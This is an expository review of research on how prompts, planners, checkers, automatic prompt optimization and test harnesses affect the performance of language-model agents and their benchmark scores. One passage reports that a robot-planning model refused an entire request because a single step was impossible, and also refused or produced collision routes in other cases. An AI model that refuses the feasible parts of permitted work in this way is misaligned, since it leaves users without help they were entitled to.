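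Paudel, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments*, had a simulated robot look for objects in 150 homes. The robot has a map of the rooms and the furniture but doesn't know what is in or on each piece. For each "container", which can be a drawer, a bed or a countertop, a language model estimates the probability that it holds the object. The planner weighs these estimates against the walking distances:

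Q(a) = D(a) + R(a) + (1 − P(a)) × Q(next)

Q(a) is the expected cost of searching container a first. D(a) is the distance to it, R(a) is the cost of searching it (zero in the simulation), and P(a) is the model's estimate of the probability that the object is there. If the object isn't there, the robot also incurs Q(next), the expected cost of the rest of the search. The planner considers up to eight promising containers at a time, sends the robot to the one with the lowest expected cost, and plans again if the object isn't there.

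Suppose container A is 2 m away and holds the object with probability 0.2. Container B is 10 m away and holds it with probability 0.7, and the two containers are 10 m apart. Searching A first takes 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 m of travel on average, and searching B first takes 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13 m. The table shows what the planner would calculate from better and worse estimates.

| Estimates for A and B | A first | B first | Choice |
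|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.7 (correct) | 10 m | 13 m | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (vague) | 7 m | 15 m | A |
| 0.02 and 0.95 (badly wrong) | 11.8 m | 10.5 m | B |

The vague estimates are wrong, but the planner still makes the right choice. In this example, it switches to B only if its estimate for B exceeds its estimate for A by more than 0.8. If it does switch, the robot walks 13 m on average instead of 10 m, a moderate loss.

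Small errors in the estimates do little harm here because they change the planner's choice only when the options are nearly equally good. With two containers a distance d apart, an error of ε in the difference between the estimates adds at most d × ε to the average distance travelled. If d is 10 m and ε is 0.1, that is at most 1 m.

Paudel and colleagues wrote three prompts for the planner's language model. Two of them describe the model's role and the house, give an example and ask for a probability, in different words. The minimal prompt only asks for the probability. For comparison, the researchers also asked each model directly which container to search next, with a prompt that included an example, a description of the house and the distances between rooms. These are the average distances the robot travelled, in the simulator's units:

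| Model | Planner, full prompt A | Planner, full prompt B | Planner, minimal prompt | Model asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 242 | 252 | 264 | 275 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 225 | 216 | 266 | 233 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 217 | 221 | 219 | 284 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 303 | 281 | 313 | 806 |

The planner did better than the direct question in 11 of the 12 comparisons. It helped Llama, the weakest model, most. When Llama chose the containers itself, the robot travelled more than twice as far as one that always went to the nearest unsearched container (354). With the planner, Llama beat that rule on all three prompts.

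The prompt still mattered when a planner chose the actions. Gemini's searches were about a fifth longer with the minimal prompt than with the full ones, and longer than when Gemini chose the containers itself. Rewording the full prompt changed the search distance by 2% to 8%, and the better wording differed between models. The averages have no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be chance.

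The study can't show whether the planner made the models less sensitive to their prompts, because it tested only one prompt for the direct question. Another prompt might have done much better or worse.

The researchers also ran five searches with a real robot in an apartment, using GPT-5. The robot travelled 15.2 m on average with a full prompt, 15.1 m with the minimal one and 21.3 m when the model chose actions directly. Five searches are too few for a firm comparison, but the full and minimal prompts gave the same distance in four of them.

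### Choosing a prompt by replaying past searches

A finished search can also help test prompts that the robot didn't use. Once the robot has found the object, the software works out which containers it would have visited with another prompt, and how far it would have walked before reaching the right one. The software assumes that no other container held the object. This can make the other prompt look worse than it was, since a drawer that the robot never opened may have held a second copy of the object.

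The standard way to choose between prompts treats them like the buttons in a bandit game. It picks the prompt with the lowest value of

C − c√(ln k / n)

where C is the prompt's average cost so far, k is the total number of searches, n is the number of searches with this prompt, and c controls how much the robot explores. The subtraction is larger for prompts with few trials, so the robot gives them another chance. Paudel and colleagues replace this value with the prompt's average replayed cost whenever the replayed cost is higher.

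For example, subtracting 60 from a prompt's average cost of 260 gives a score of 200, so the standard method chooses that prompt over one that scores 230. If replays show that the first prompt's average cost would have been 265, its score becomes 265, and the robot doesn't have to make more long walks to find out that the prompt is poor.

The researchers compared the two methods on nine strategies: six combinations of planner prompt and model, the two models asked directly, and the nearest-container rule. After 100 searches, the replay method's average distance was 6.5% lower than the other method's. Its regret, the extra distance compared with always using the best strategy, was 33.8% lower.

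Replay also worked for the models that chose containers directly, so it doesn't require a planner. It needs software that can calculate how a different choice would have turned out. That is easy when furniture stays where it is, but much harder when an agent talks to a customer, who might have answered a different question differently. Somebody also has to supply the candidate prompts, unless software rewrites them automatically.

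### Letting the model write the rules

With a code world model, a search algorithm looks ahead using a program that the language model has written. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares this with asking the language model itself to predict the result of each action. In a small test world, search with the model-written program scored 7.5, the same as search with the true rules. Search with the language model's own predictions scored 0.0, below both a simple rule of thumb (5.0) and random actions (3.8).

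Part of that zero may reflect replies that the software couldn't read and therefore treated as predictions that nothing would change. The search also looked only two steps ahead instead of three, because the predictions took 86 seconds per episode, compared with 0.03 for the program. Still, a planner that relies on bad predictions can evidently do worse than no planner.

Programs have the advantage that software can test them before the first move. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a program for each of ten games, using the rules and five recorded matches. Their software used the recordings to test whether the program produced the recorded next position after a given move. It returned the errors to the model until the program passed every test or the model had used 500 calls. Connect Four took two calls on average, and a new card game called Hand of War took 144.

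Search with these programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games, with Hand of War as the exception. The reasons for the wins varied, as the five games without hidden information show:

| Game | Search agent's wins in 200 matches | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 |
| Chess variant | 200 | 189 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 |
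| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 |

A player who failed to make a legal move forfeited, and the arena didn't show players which moves were legal. The backgammon and chess results are therefore little evidence of who plans better. Both games resemble the household game without its action list. Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence that search improves strategy.

The search agent's win over Gemini at gin rummy was misleading. The program still failed about 22% of its tests after 500 calls, and the agent won because Gemini forfeited nearly every match. Against an opponent that searched with the correct rules, the agent forfeited 94% of matches.

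### A program can pass every test and still lose

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* tests what happens when the prompt leaves out a rule. The game is a small chess variant with an added tiebreak: if neither side has won after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides about half of the games between agents that search well, but only 2.5% of games with random moves. The tests came from 40 random games. If a rule decides a share r of random games, the chance that N games never reveal it is

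(1 − r)ᴺ

which is about 36% here. In 20 attempts with the incomplete rules, nine programs passed every test. Search with these nine scored 34.5% against search with the true rules, counting draws as half a win, where an even match would give about 50%. A handwritten program that lacked only the tiebreak scored 40.4%, so the other programs probably had further small faults.

Testing on 117 random games instead of 40 would reduce the chance of missing the tiebreak rule to 5%. But finding the error isn't enough to fix it. In ten of the 20 attempts, the tests included a game decided by the tiebreak, and none of those programs ever passed. In a separate experiment, two models received 54 real examples of the rule being applied, and neither added it to the program. When the prompt stated the rule, the smaller model wrote it correctly on the first attempt. No form of example worked, though the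 researcher ran each of these repairs only once.

A missing fact in the prompt is as serious for a code world model as for a language-model policy. But good tests can reveal the problem in a code world model before anyone relies on it, while a policy with the same gap in its prompt would lose more games.

### From no description to a full one

In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) varied how much information about the world the prompt contained. Their agent moves through grid worlds and sees only a 3-by-3 area. A language model uses ten recorded episodes to write a program that describes how episodes start, what actions do, what the agent sees and what earns a reward. Software checks how well the program explains the recorded observations and returns the failures to the model for correction. A planner then chooses the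 actions, and the model can revise the program between episodes.

The prompts had four levels. For a world with a wall of lava, the first had no description and the second was only "10x10 grid with lava." The third described the wall, the gap in it, the start and the goal. The fourth added that the positions of the wall and the gap change between episodes.

The table compares the two extremes. It also shows the same planner with a correct handwritten program, and the language model choosing actions directly, given the full description. The scores are average rewards, which are higher when the agent reaches the goal sooner.

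| World | Planner, no description | Planner, full description | Planner, correct program | Model directly, full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in a corner | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Four rooms | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Lava | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Locked door | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Between these extremes, the effect of each level depended on the world. In some worlds the recordings partly made up for the missing description, but in others scores improved only when the prompt described the layout.

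In the lava world, the planning agent's score fell from 0.59 to zero without a description, so a planner does not always prevent collapse. In the other three worlds, the planner without a description scored higher than the model acting directly with a full one. However, the planner had an advantage in that comparison because it had the recordings and could learn between episodes. The scores without a description also come from only nine episodes per world.

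Six and colleagues also worked out which errors in a program matter. In another of their worlds, a gripper moves blocks between three columns. Neither the description nor the recordings settled what happens when the gripper tries to move past the end of the row. It should stay put, but in 11 of 30 test episodes the program made it reappear at the other end. Although these programs predicted 83% of all transitions correctly, the agent scored zero in all 11 episodes because the planner kept choosing a shortcut that didn't exist. In the other 19 episodes, the agent did as well as with the true rules.

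In the lava world, half of the final programs also contained an error, treating lava as a wall when stepping into it ends the episode. The agent still scored 0.46 on average with these programs, compared with 0.51 for programs without errors, because a planner avoids lava under either rule. As with the robot's estimates, an error does serious harm when it makes a bad action look like the best one, which the share of correct predictions doesn't measure.

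Run-to-run variation remains a problem. When the researchers sent the same request for the block program 50 times, only 36% of the replies were fully correct. The paper also reports 44 correct programs out of 50 single requests, so the true rate is unclear. When a neutral sentence replaced the description, one program in ten was correct and only three in ten ran at all. However, a developer can request several programs and test them all before choosing one, whereas a language-model policy generates a new answer at every step.

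### Blocking invalid actions

In another approach, the language model proposes actions and software checks them. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition between language models. The researchers had Flash write code to check moves in 145 text games and revise it after feedback from each game. The finished code blocked every illegal move, and with it Flash outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

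In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the whole policy as code. On 16 single-player games, this code scored higher on average than Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.2. No language model runs during play, so the prompt can affect only how the code is written.

*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) adds a planner that also repairs invalid actions. An expert first writes down what each action requires and what it changes. In the book task, the model might propose putting a book on the bed while the book is still in a drawer. The agent must be holding the book to do this, so the planner inserts the steps of opening the drawer and taking the book. In the full version, the language model also translates the task into a formal goal, and the planner tries to solve the whole task before prompting the model for an action.

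The researchers left the model's prompt, which had no worked examples, unchanged throughout. These are the success rates on the 134 household games:

| System | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 35.1% | 61.9% |
| With checks and repairs | 81.3% | 97.0% |
| With checks, repairs and full planning | 99.3% | 98.5% |

These gains are as large as any that a better prompt has produced in this game. In the full version, the planner chose about four fifths of the actions, so the model's judgement mattered less. But the experiment didn't vary the prompt, so it doesn't show how much a worse one would have hurt performance.

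The checks also helped when the planner could rarely solve the whole task. One set of 16 harder household tasks included "Rinse off the pan", for which the agent had no "rinse" command and had to find another way. GPT-4o solved five of the 16 on its own and 15 as part of the full system. In ten tasks with a real four-legged robot, the full system succeeded in all ten, the model alone in five, and the planner alone in three.

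The expert's rules contain much of what a good task description would. The system still needs that knowledge, but written in a formal language so that the planner can enforce it. The planner applies a formal rule every time, even when the rule is wrong, whereas a model can overlook a sentence in its prompt.

### Which errors can tests find?

With a planner or checker, results still depend on the prompt, but mostly in a step where people can test for errors. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) shows how useful a precise test can be. The language model writes a function that scores how close each state is to the goal. A checker then looks for states from which no action improves the score, since an agent that follows the score would get stuck there. It stops at the first such state and returns it to the model as a counterexample. The method needed about a seventh as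 many programs as the best earlier method and solved more tasks without search.

Such a checker compares the function with a formal description of the problem, so it can't detect errors in the description itself. Similarly, a planner can't detect that it was given the wrong goal. If the model translates "put two books on the bed" into a goal with one book, every action can pass the checks even though the task fails.

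Translating the problem into a form the planner can use is a weak point. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems and tested four reasoning models. The models either wrote the plan themselves or translated the problem into a formal language for a planner to solve. The added sentence consistently halved performance. It changed the task as well as the wording, so the result isn't evidence that the models are sensitive to paraphrases. But a planner can't obey a constraint that the model failed to translate, and a test will reveal the omission only if someone knows to check for that constraint.

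## Can people without prompting expertise get a reliable agent?

Researchers wrote almost all of the prompts described so far and could test and revise them before measuring anything. Someone with a new household robot would more likely type a single request and expect it to work.

### 226 newcomers and a robot

Dicke (2026), in *Navigating Task Complexity*, studied such requests at Delft University of Technology with 226 engineering master's students who were new to prompting robots. Working mostly in pairs, the students wrote instructions for a four-legged robot on a 13-by-7 grid with obstacles. The model answered with a complete route, which software checked in simulation.

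In the first task, the robot had to visit three checkpoints in any order. The second task fixed the order and forbade entering any square twice, and the third added a fourth checkpoint. For the first task, the students wrote one prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a cheap model that doesn't reason before answering, and another for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does. They used only Gemini 2.5 Pro for the two harder tasks.

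| Task and model | Success | Refusal | Faulty route |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 4.1% | 73.9% |
| First task, 2.5 Pro | 51.5% | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| Second task, 2.5 Pro | 33.7% | 5.1% | 61.2% |
| Third task, 2.5 Pro | 22.0% | 15.9% | 62.1% |

In the first task, 61.0% of Flash-Lite's answers and 31.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reasoning model, included a collision. Pro planned a collision there six times as often as it refused, and even in the third task, about four fifths of its failures were faulty routes. Dicke's conclusion that it preferred to refuse rather than give an unsafe plan is therefore too generous.

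The students had more help than a typical chatbot user. Dicke's system prompt contained the map, the move command, the output format, a rule against crossing obstacles and two examples. But it did not mention the required order or the ban on revisiting squares, so the students had to state these rules themselves. If they forgot one, the model could fail the task even if it followed every instruction it was given.

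The system prompt also told the model to answer "FAIL" if the user suggested an impossible action. One request was to visit all the checkpoints and then spin once. The robot had no spin command, so the model refused the whole request, including the part it could have carried out.

Detailed prompts worked better for the weaker model, Flash-Lite. It succeeded with 38.1% of the prompts that listed at least three coordinates or explicit move commands, and with 13.6% of those that stated only the goal. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two kinds did about equally well in the first task. In the third task, detailed prompts succeeded about 35% of the time and goal-only prompts 15%, but there were only 15 detailed prompts. The students also chose their own style, so the more careful students may have written the detailed prompts.

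Temperature, which the students did not control, had a larger effect. In a separate comparison on the second task, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with 37.9% of prompts at temperature 0 and 8.9% at temperature 0.5.

The study included no experts, so it can't show how many of the failures came from inexperience and how many from the limits of the model. The comparison between models is also unclear because the students wrote different prompts for each; 42 were detailed for Flash-Lite and 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the first task, instructors showed the students good and bad examples and suggested giving route hints, so the later prompts were not quite those of beginners. On the other hand, the students could not revise a prompt after seeing the route, as most people would at home.

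Still, about half of the first requests to a capable 2025 model failed on an easy task with a complete map. Ordinary route-finding software could have solved that task given the checkpoints, so a better design might have used the model only to work out where the user wanted the robot to go.

### How software rewrites a prompt

Automatic prompt optimization replaces the expert with a search program. Many recent papers use or compare themselves with a method called GEPA, which Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. It repeats these steps:

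1. The software picks a prompt from a pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
2. The agent attempts a few training tasks with it.
3. A language model reads the record of these attempts, including what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The agent tries the same tasks with the revision. If it does better, it goes on to a larger set of validation tasks.
5. The revision joins the pool. When the budget runs out, the software returns the prompt with the best validation score.

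In the first step, GEPA picks among prompts that do best on at least some tasks, even if their average is low. Suppose an agent finds the book in eight of ten rooms with prompt A and in only three with prompt B, but two of those three are rooms where it fails with A. GEPA keeps B because a later revision may build on what B gets right.

The model that writes the revisions also needs a prompt. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) includes one that instructs the model to quote failed outputs next to the expected ones, make small edits, and never copy test cases or their answers into the new prompt.

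The tests in step 4 are essential. When Fernandes and colleagues kept every edit, good or bad, their agent ended up no better than it began.

### Robots that edit their prompts after a failure

*Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (Kawabe and Takano, 2026) applies a related method to teams of household robots. GPT-4o divides an instruction among the robots and writes each part as a formal problem for a planner. If the plan fails, GPT-4o uses the error message to edit its own prompts and tries again, for up to five rounds.

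In one example, the robots had to put a tomato in the fridge and turn off the light. The first attempt failed because the fridge was closed, so GPT-4o added a rule to the prompt that a robot must open it first. The second failed because the robot that had opened the fridge was blocking it. GPT-4o added a rule that the robot must then move out of the way, and the third attempt worked. The system also stored general versions of both rules for later tasks.

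On a benchmark of 70 tasks, the full system had a success rate of 0.84. Without prompt optimization, the rate fell to 0.47 and the average computing time fell from 173 to 32 seconds. The system requires no expertise from the user. On 20 commands that deliberately left out important details, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 45% for the best earlier system.

However, the full system gets several attempts at the same task and learns what went wrong each time. Kawabe and Takano did not test a version that retries with the error message but leaves the prompts unchanged, so we can't tell how much of the 37-point gain came from better prompts. Success was still 0.80 when robots of the same type did not share what they had learned, which suggests the system mostly fixed the current task.

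### GEPA on long computer tasks

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether such gains last. Their agent used GPT-5.5 to do difficult jobs by typing computer commands, such as recovering a password or setting up a web server. GEPA had 200 attempts to improve the prompt on 12 tasks. They then added ten tasks and tested the agent again, first without further tuning and then after another 200 attempts.

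| Agent | 12 tuned tasks | All 22, no further tuning | All 22, tuned again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

RELAI-VCL can edit the agent's harness as well as its prompt, and it rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. The researchers work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL.

Each agent attempted each task only twice in the final tests, so GEPA's first gain was 17 successes instead of 15, and its later loss was 24 instead of 25. These differences are far too small to show an effect either way. The prompt itself is better evidence that GEPA had overfitted. It grew from 5 lines to 103, and the new lines were mostly lessons about particular tasks among the first 12, which are of little use on other tasks.

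*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) reports a milder case on the same benchmark. A prompt that scored 63.6% on validation tasks scored three points lower after further edits, although the training scores had looked encouraging.

### What an ordinary user lacks

All of these methods need a way to score each attempt and a place where the agent can fail repeatedly. Wang and colleagues point out that real users rarely have either. Users often have only one failed attempt, incomplete information about what went wrong, and no way to reproduce the failure. Replaying past searches, as the object-finding robot did, reduces the number of real trials needed but works only in some settings.

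Prompt optimization also takes time and money. The agents in the first 12 computer tasks had up to 15 minutes per attempt, so 200 attempts run one after another could take 50 hours. Optimization is much cheaper when each decision takes one model call and has a known answer. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) did 141 optimization runs on chess puzzles for about $800, including the cost of testing the results.

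Optimizing the prompt didn't guarantee an improvement, even with 559 training puzzles. Only four of the eight models improved significantly with any of the six methods tested, and the largest gain was from 26.3% to 33.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna didn't improve with any method, and one method lowered its score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

The user also needs enough test tasks, because the best of many prompts will look good partly by luck. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the size of this false gain as

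(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation tasks, k is the number of prompts tried, and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the change in score. In one of their runs, n was 100, k was 20 and σ was 0.323. The formula gives a gain of 7.9 points even if none of the prompts is really better than the original. It is a rough estimate, and their simulation gave a typical value of 5.9. With only 25 tasks, both figures would double.

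In another run, an optimizer called SkillOpt raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on validation questions from 62.0 to 77.6, but the score on new questions fell by 3.2 points. These were reading questions, not agent tasks, but the same problem can arise when software picks the best of many prompts.

Optimization can work when the starting prompt leaves room for improvement. GEPA raised the same model's accuracy on new maths problems from 82.8% to 90.4%, starting from a one-line prompt. In a pilot that started from a hand-tuned prompt, neither optimizer found a better one. People who cannot write good prompts may have the most to gain from these tools, though they are the least likely to have a set of test tasks.

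### Moving a tuned prompt to another model

Most users could avoid tuning a prompt themselves if someone else's tuned prompt worked for them. Lesort and colleagues tested this by giving each model the chess prompts tuned for the others. Of 49 such pairings, 31 improved the average score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt behind the largest gain, tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, improved the scores of all seven others, some only very slightly.

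A tuned prompt may not help with a closely related task either. Three models whose puzzle scores had improved played up to ten moves of a game against a strong chess program. The tuned prompts did not significantly improve the average quality of their moves.

*VeRO* (2026) found that changes to agents tuned for GPT-4.1 mini usually also helped the larger GPT-4.1 if they had helped the smaller model. Some large gains on GAIA and on a retail version of τ-bench carried over to other companies' models, but Gemini Flash and Qwen3-4B sometimes got worse. The changes included tools and workflows, so the results don't show the effect of prompts alone.

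Results on other kinds of tasks are also mixed. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), advice drawn from a model's own past reasoning raised its score by 3.5 points on average, while advice from another model raised it by 1.3. In the worst case, from *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a grammar-correction prompt tuned for Gemini cut the score of the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 50.7 to 23.6.

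### When the provider updates the model

A prompt can also stop working when the provider replaces the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this for models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right. This figure leaves out the judgements that only GPT-5 Mini got right, so it doesn't measure the overall change in accuracy. Some judgements might also have changed if the researchers had run GPT-4o Mini again.

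*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found the same pattern on other benchmarks. An update can raise average accuracy and still make the model fail on cases it used to get right, and no single measure, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which ones. If an update stops a robot from fetching the medicine someone takes every morning, improvement at most other tasks hardly makes up for it.

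### Letting the agent ask

An agent could instead ask for whatever the user left out. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*. In one experiment, agents had to fix software bugs from a vague description, but they could question a second language model that played the user and knew the details. For comparison, the researchers gave the agents the full description from the start. Scores are out of 1, with higher scores for better fixes.

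| Agent's model | Vague description, with questions | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.135 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.031 | 0.329 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.135 | 0.317 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.035 | 0.285 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 asked at least one question in every task, so its low score must come from asking the wrong questions or getting poor answers. The simulated users had instructions to reveal as little as possible in each reply. In another version, the agent questioned a cooperative planner instead, and Seed-OSS-36B scored 0.298, close to its score with the full description. The agent may well do much better with a helpful user, although the two versions aren't strictly comparable because the planner could also offer guidance.

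The experiment did not test agents that received the vague description but could not ask questions. It therefore shows how much information was still missing after agents asked questions, but not how much the questions helped.

Ma and colleagues then used prompt optimization to improve how the agents asked for information. In the setting where DeepSeek-V3.2 could choose between free-text questions and forms, its score rose substantially, from 0.140 to 0.214. A user who knew what to include from the start would still have got a much better result.

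### Templates from developers

Developers can find out in advance what users tend to leave out, and supply it in a template. Users of Liu and colleagues' structural engineering agent only described a beam, and the developers' prompt supplied the examples and rules that the agent depended on. In the Delft study, a template with the rules about order and revisiting squares would have removed one way for the students to fail.

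A template can also be a form with a field for each piece of information the agent needs. In the main experiments by Ma and colleagues, forms suited the simulated users' preferences best in 10 of 14 combinations of benchmark and models. But agents that asked free-text questions completed their tasks better than agents that used forms in 9 of the 14. A fixed form leaves out problems that its designer didn't foresee, but that can't fully explain this result because these agents wrote their own forms.

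None of these studies gave the same beginners the same task with and without a template, which would be the most direct test of how much expertise a developer can supply. Templates also need upkeep. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), researchers designed an agent's prompt and tools around GPT-4.1. The design's advantage was smaller with newer models, and the researchers suggest tuning it again for each new generation.

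## What does a benchmark score mean when it depends on the prompt?

A benchmark score measures a model together with its prompt and harness, so one model can have more than one correct score, although leaderboards often list only the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

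### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar gap in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tested both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

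| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects this model's results with the adapter, but the standard results alone would suggest that it matters enormously.

The adapter mainly changes the history h in the formula π(a | h, p; θ), not the written prompt p, so this gap is not evidence that Astra is sensitive to the wording of its prompt. Changing the harness usually changes much more than the prompt, because a harness can also change the tools, how software reads the model's commands, and what happens after an error.

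OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support OpenAI's claim that these settings matter.

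ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standardised setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported the exchange. A shared setup prevents a company from winning through better software around its model, but it can handicap a model trained to rely on features the setup lacks.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is a clear mistake. OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on Astra's score of 99.9%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That score is 92 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%. When both models use ARC Prize's standard harness, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large.

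### How far can a harness move a score?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that comparing models by their scores on long tasks is valid only if the testers disclose the harness. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. The minimal harness never retried a failed tool call or checked the model's work. The improved one condensed the history, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed calls. The full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the average success rate over two runs.

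| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points. Within a single harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart, and a different model scored highest in each harness.

The effect of the harness is convincing because all three models improved at each step. The evidence for changes in ranking is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, which is the most that three models and three harnesses can produce. But if the models were equally good and chance decided the order in each harness, there would be six reversals 47% of the time. The researchers also chose models of similar strength and harnesses that differed a lot. Their main figure is that the variance between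 harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, and they acknowledge that this is not universal.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) provide firmer evidence in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, although they were studying chance. They ran each agent ten times on all 500 tasks of the same benchmark. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in a simple harness called nano-agent and 34.9% in another called R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained in R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 therefore solved about twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, but about the same number in R2E-Gym.

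Zhang and colleagues propose publishing a "harness card" with every score. It would list the tools, the time and step limits, how the harness manages the history, when it retries, how it checks answers, what it records and what the agent is allowed to do. The card should also include the complete prompt, since Fernandes and colleagues found that a few added sentences can make a large difference. Readers could then see when two scores came from different conditions, but they would need another test to learn what the scores would have been under the same conditions.

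### Three questions that need different tests

People use the same benchmarks to compare models, to compare finished products and to find out how dependable a product is. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) separate these uses by what the tester keeps fixed:

| Question | Kept the same | Allowed to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better under equal conditions? | Prompt, harness, tasks and budget | The model |
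| Which tuned system is better? | Tasks, scoring and budget | Everything the developers choose, including prompt and harness |
| How well does a system hold up? | The system | Conditions the tester lists in advance, such as users' requests |

ARC Prize's two kinds of score have been compared to measurements in motor racing. Scores from its standard harness are like tests of an engine on a bench, where one engine can be compared directly with another. Scores with provider adapters are like lap times, which also depend on the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy. These scores compare tuned systems, provided that every company gets an adapter. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them.

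The answer to the third question depends on who writes the prompt. Zhu and colleagues point out that changing a prompt can test the robustness of a model, but not of a finished system that has that prompt built in. If a company sells a robot with a fixed system prompt, replacing that prompt creates a different product. The relevant test varies what owners type, as Rabanser and colleagues did for their robustness ratio. A developer who is still choosing a model has good reason to vary the system prompt too, as Wiedmann and colleagues did in their factorial study.

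*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) paired five harnesses with four models on office and coding tasks with missing software, network failures and distracting files. An agent's robustness to these problems depended on both the model and the harness.

### Two planners and three prompts

Suppose a tester gives the same 100 tasks to two language-model agents, planner A and planner B, with each of three prompts:

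| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 90% | 88% | 5% | 61% | 5% |
| Planner B | 70% | 68% | 66% | 68% | 66% |

Planner A scores 20 points higher than planner B when each gets its best prompt, but planner B scores 7 points higher on the mean and 61 points higher on the worst prompt. Planner A has the higher median, at 88% against 68%, but the median doesn't show how sharply its score drops on its worst prompt.

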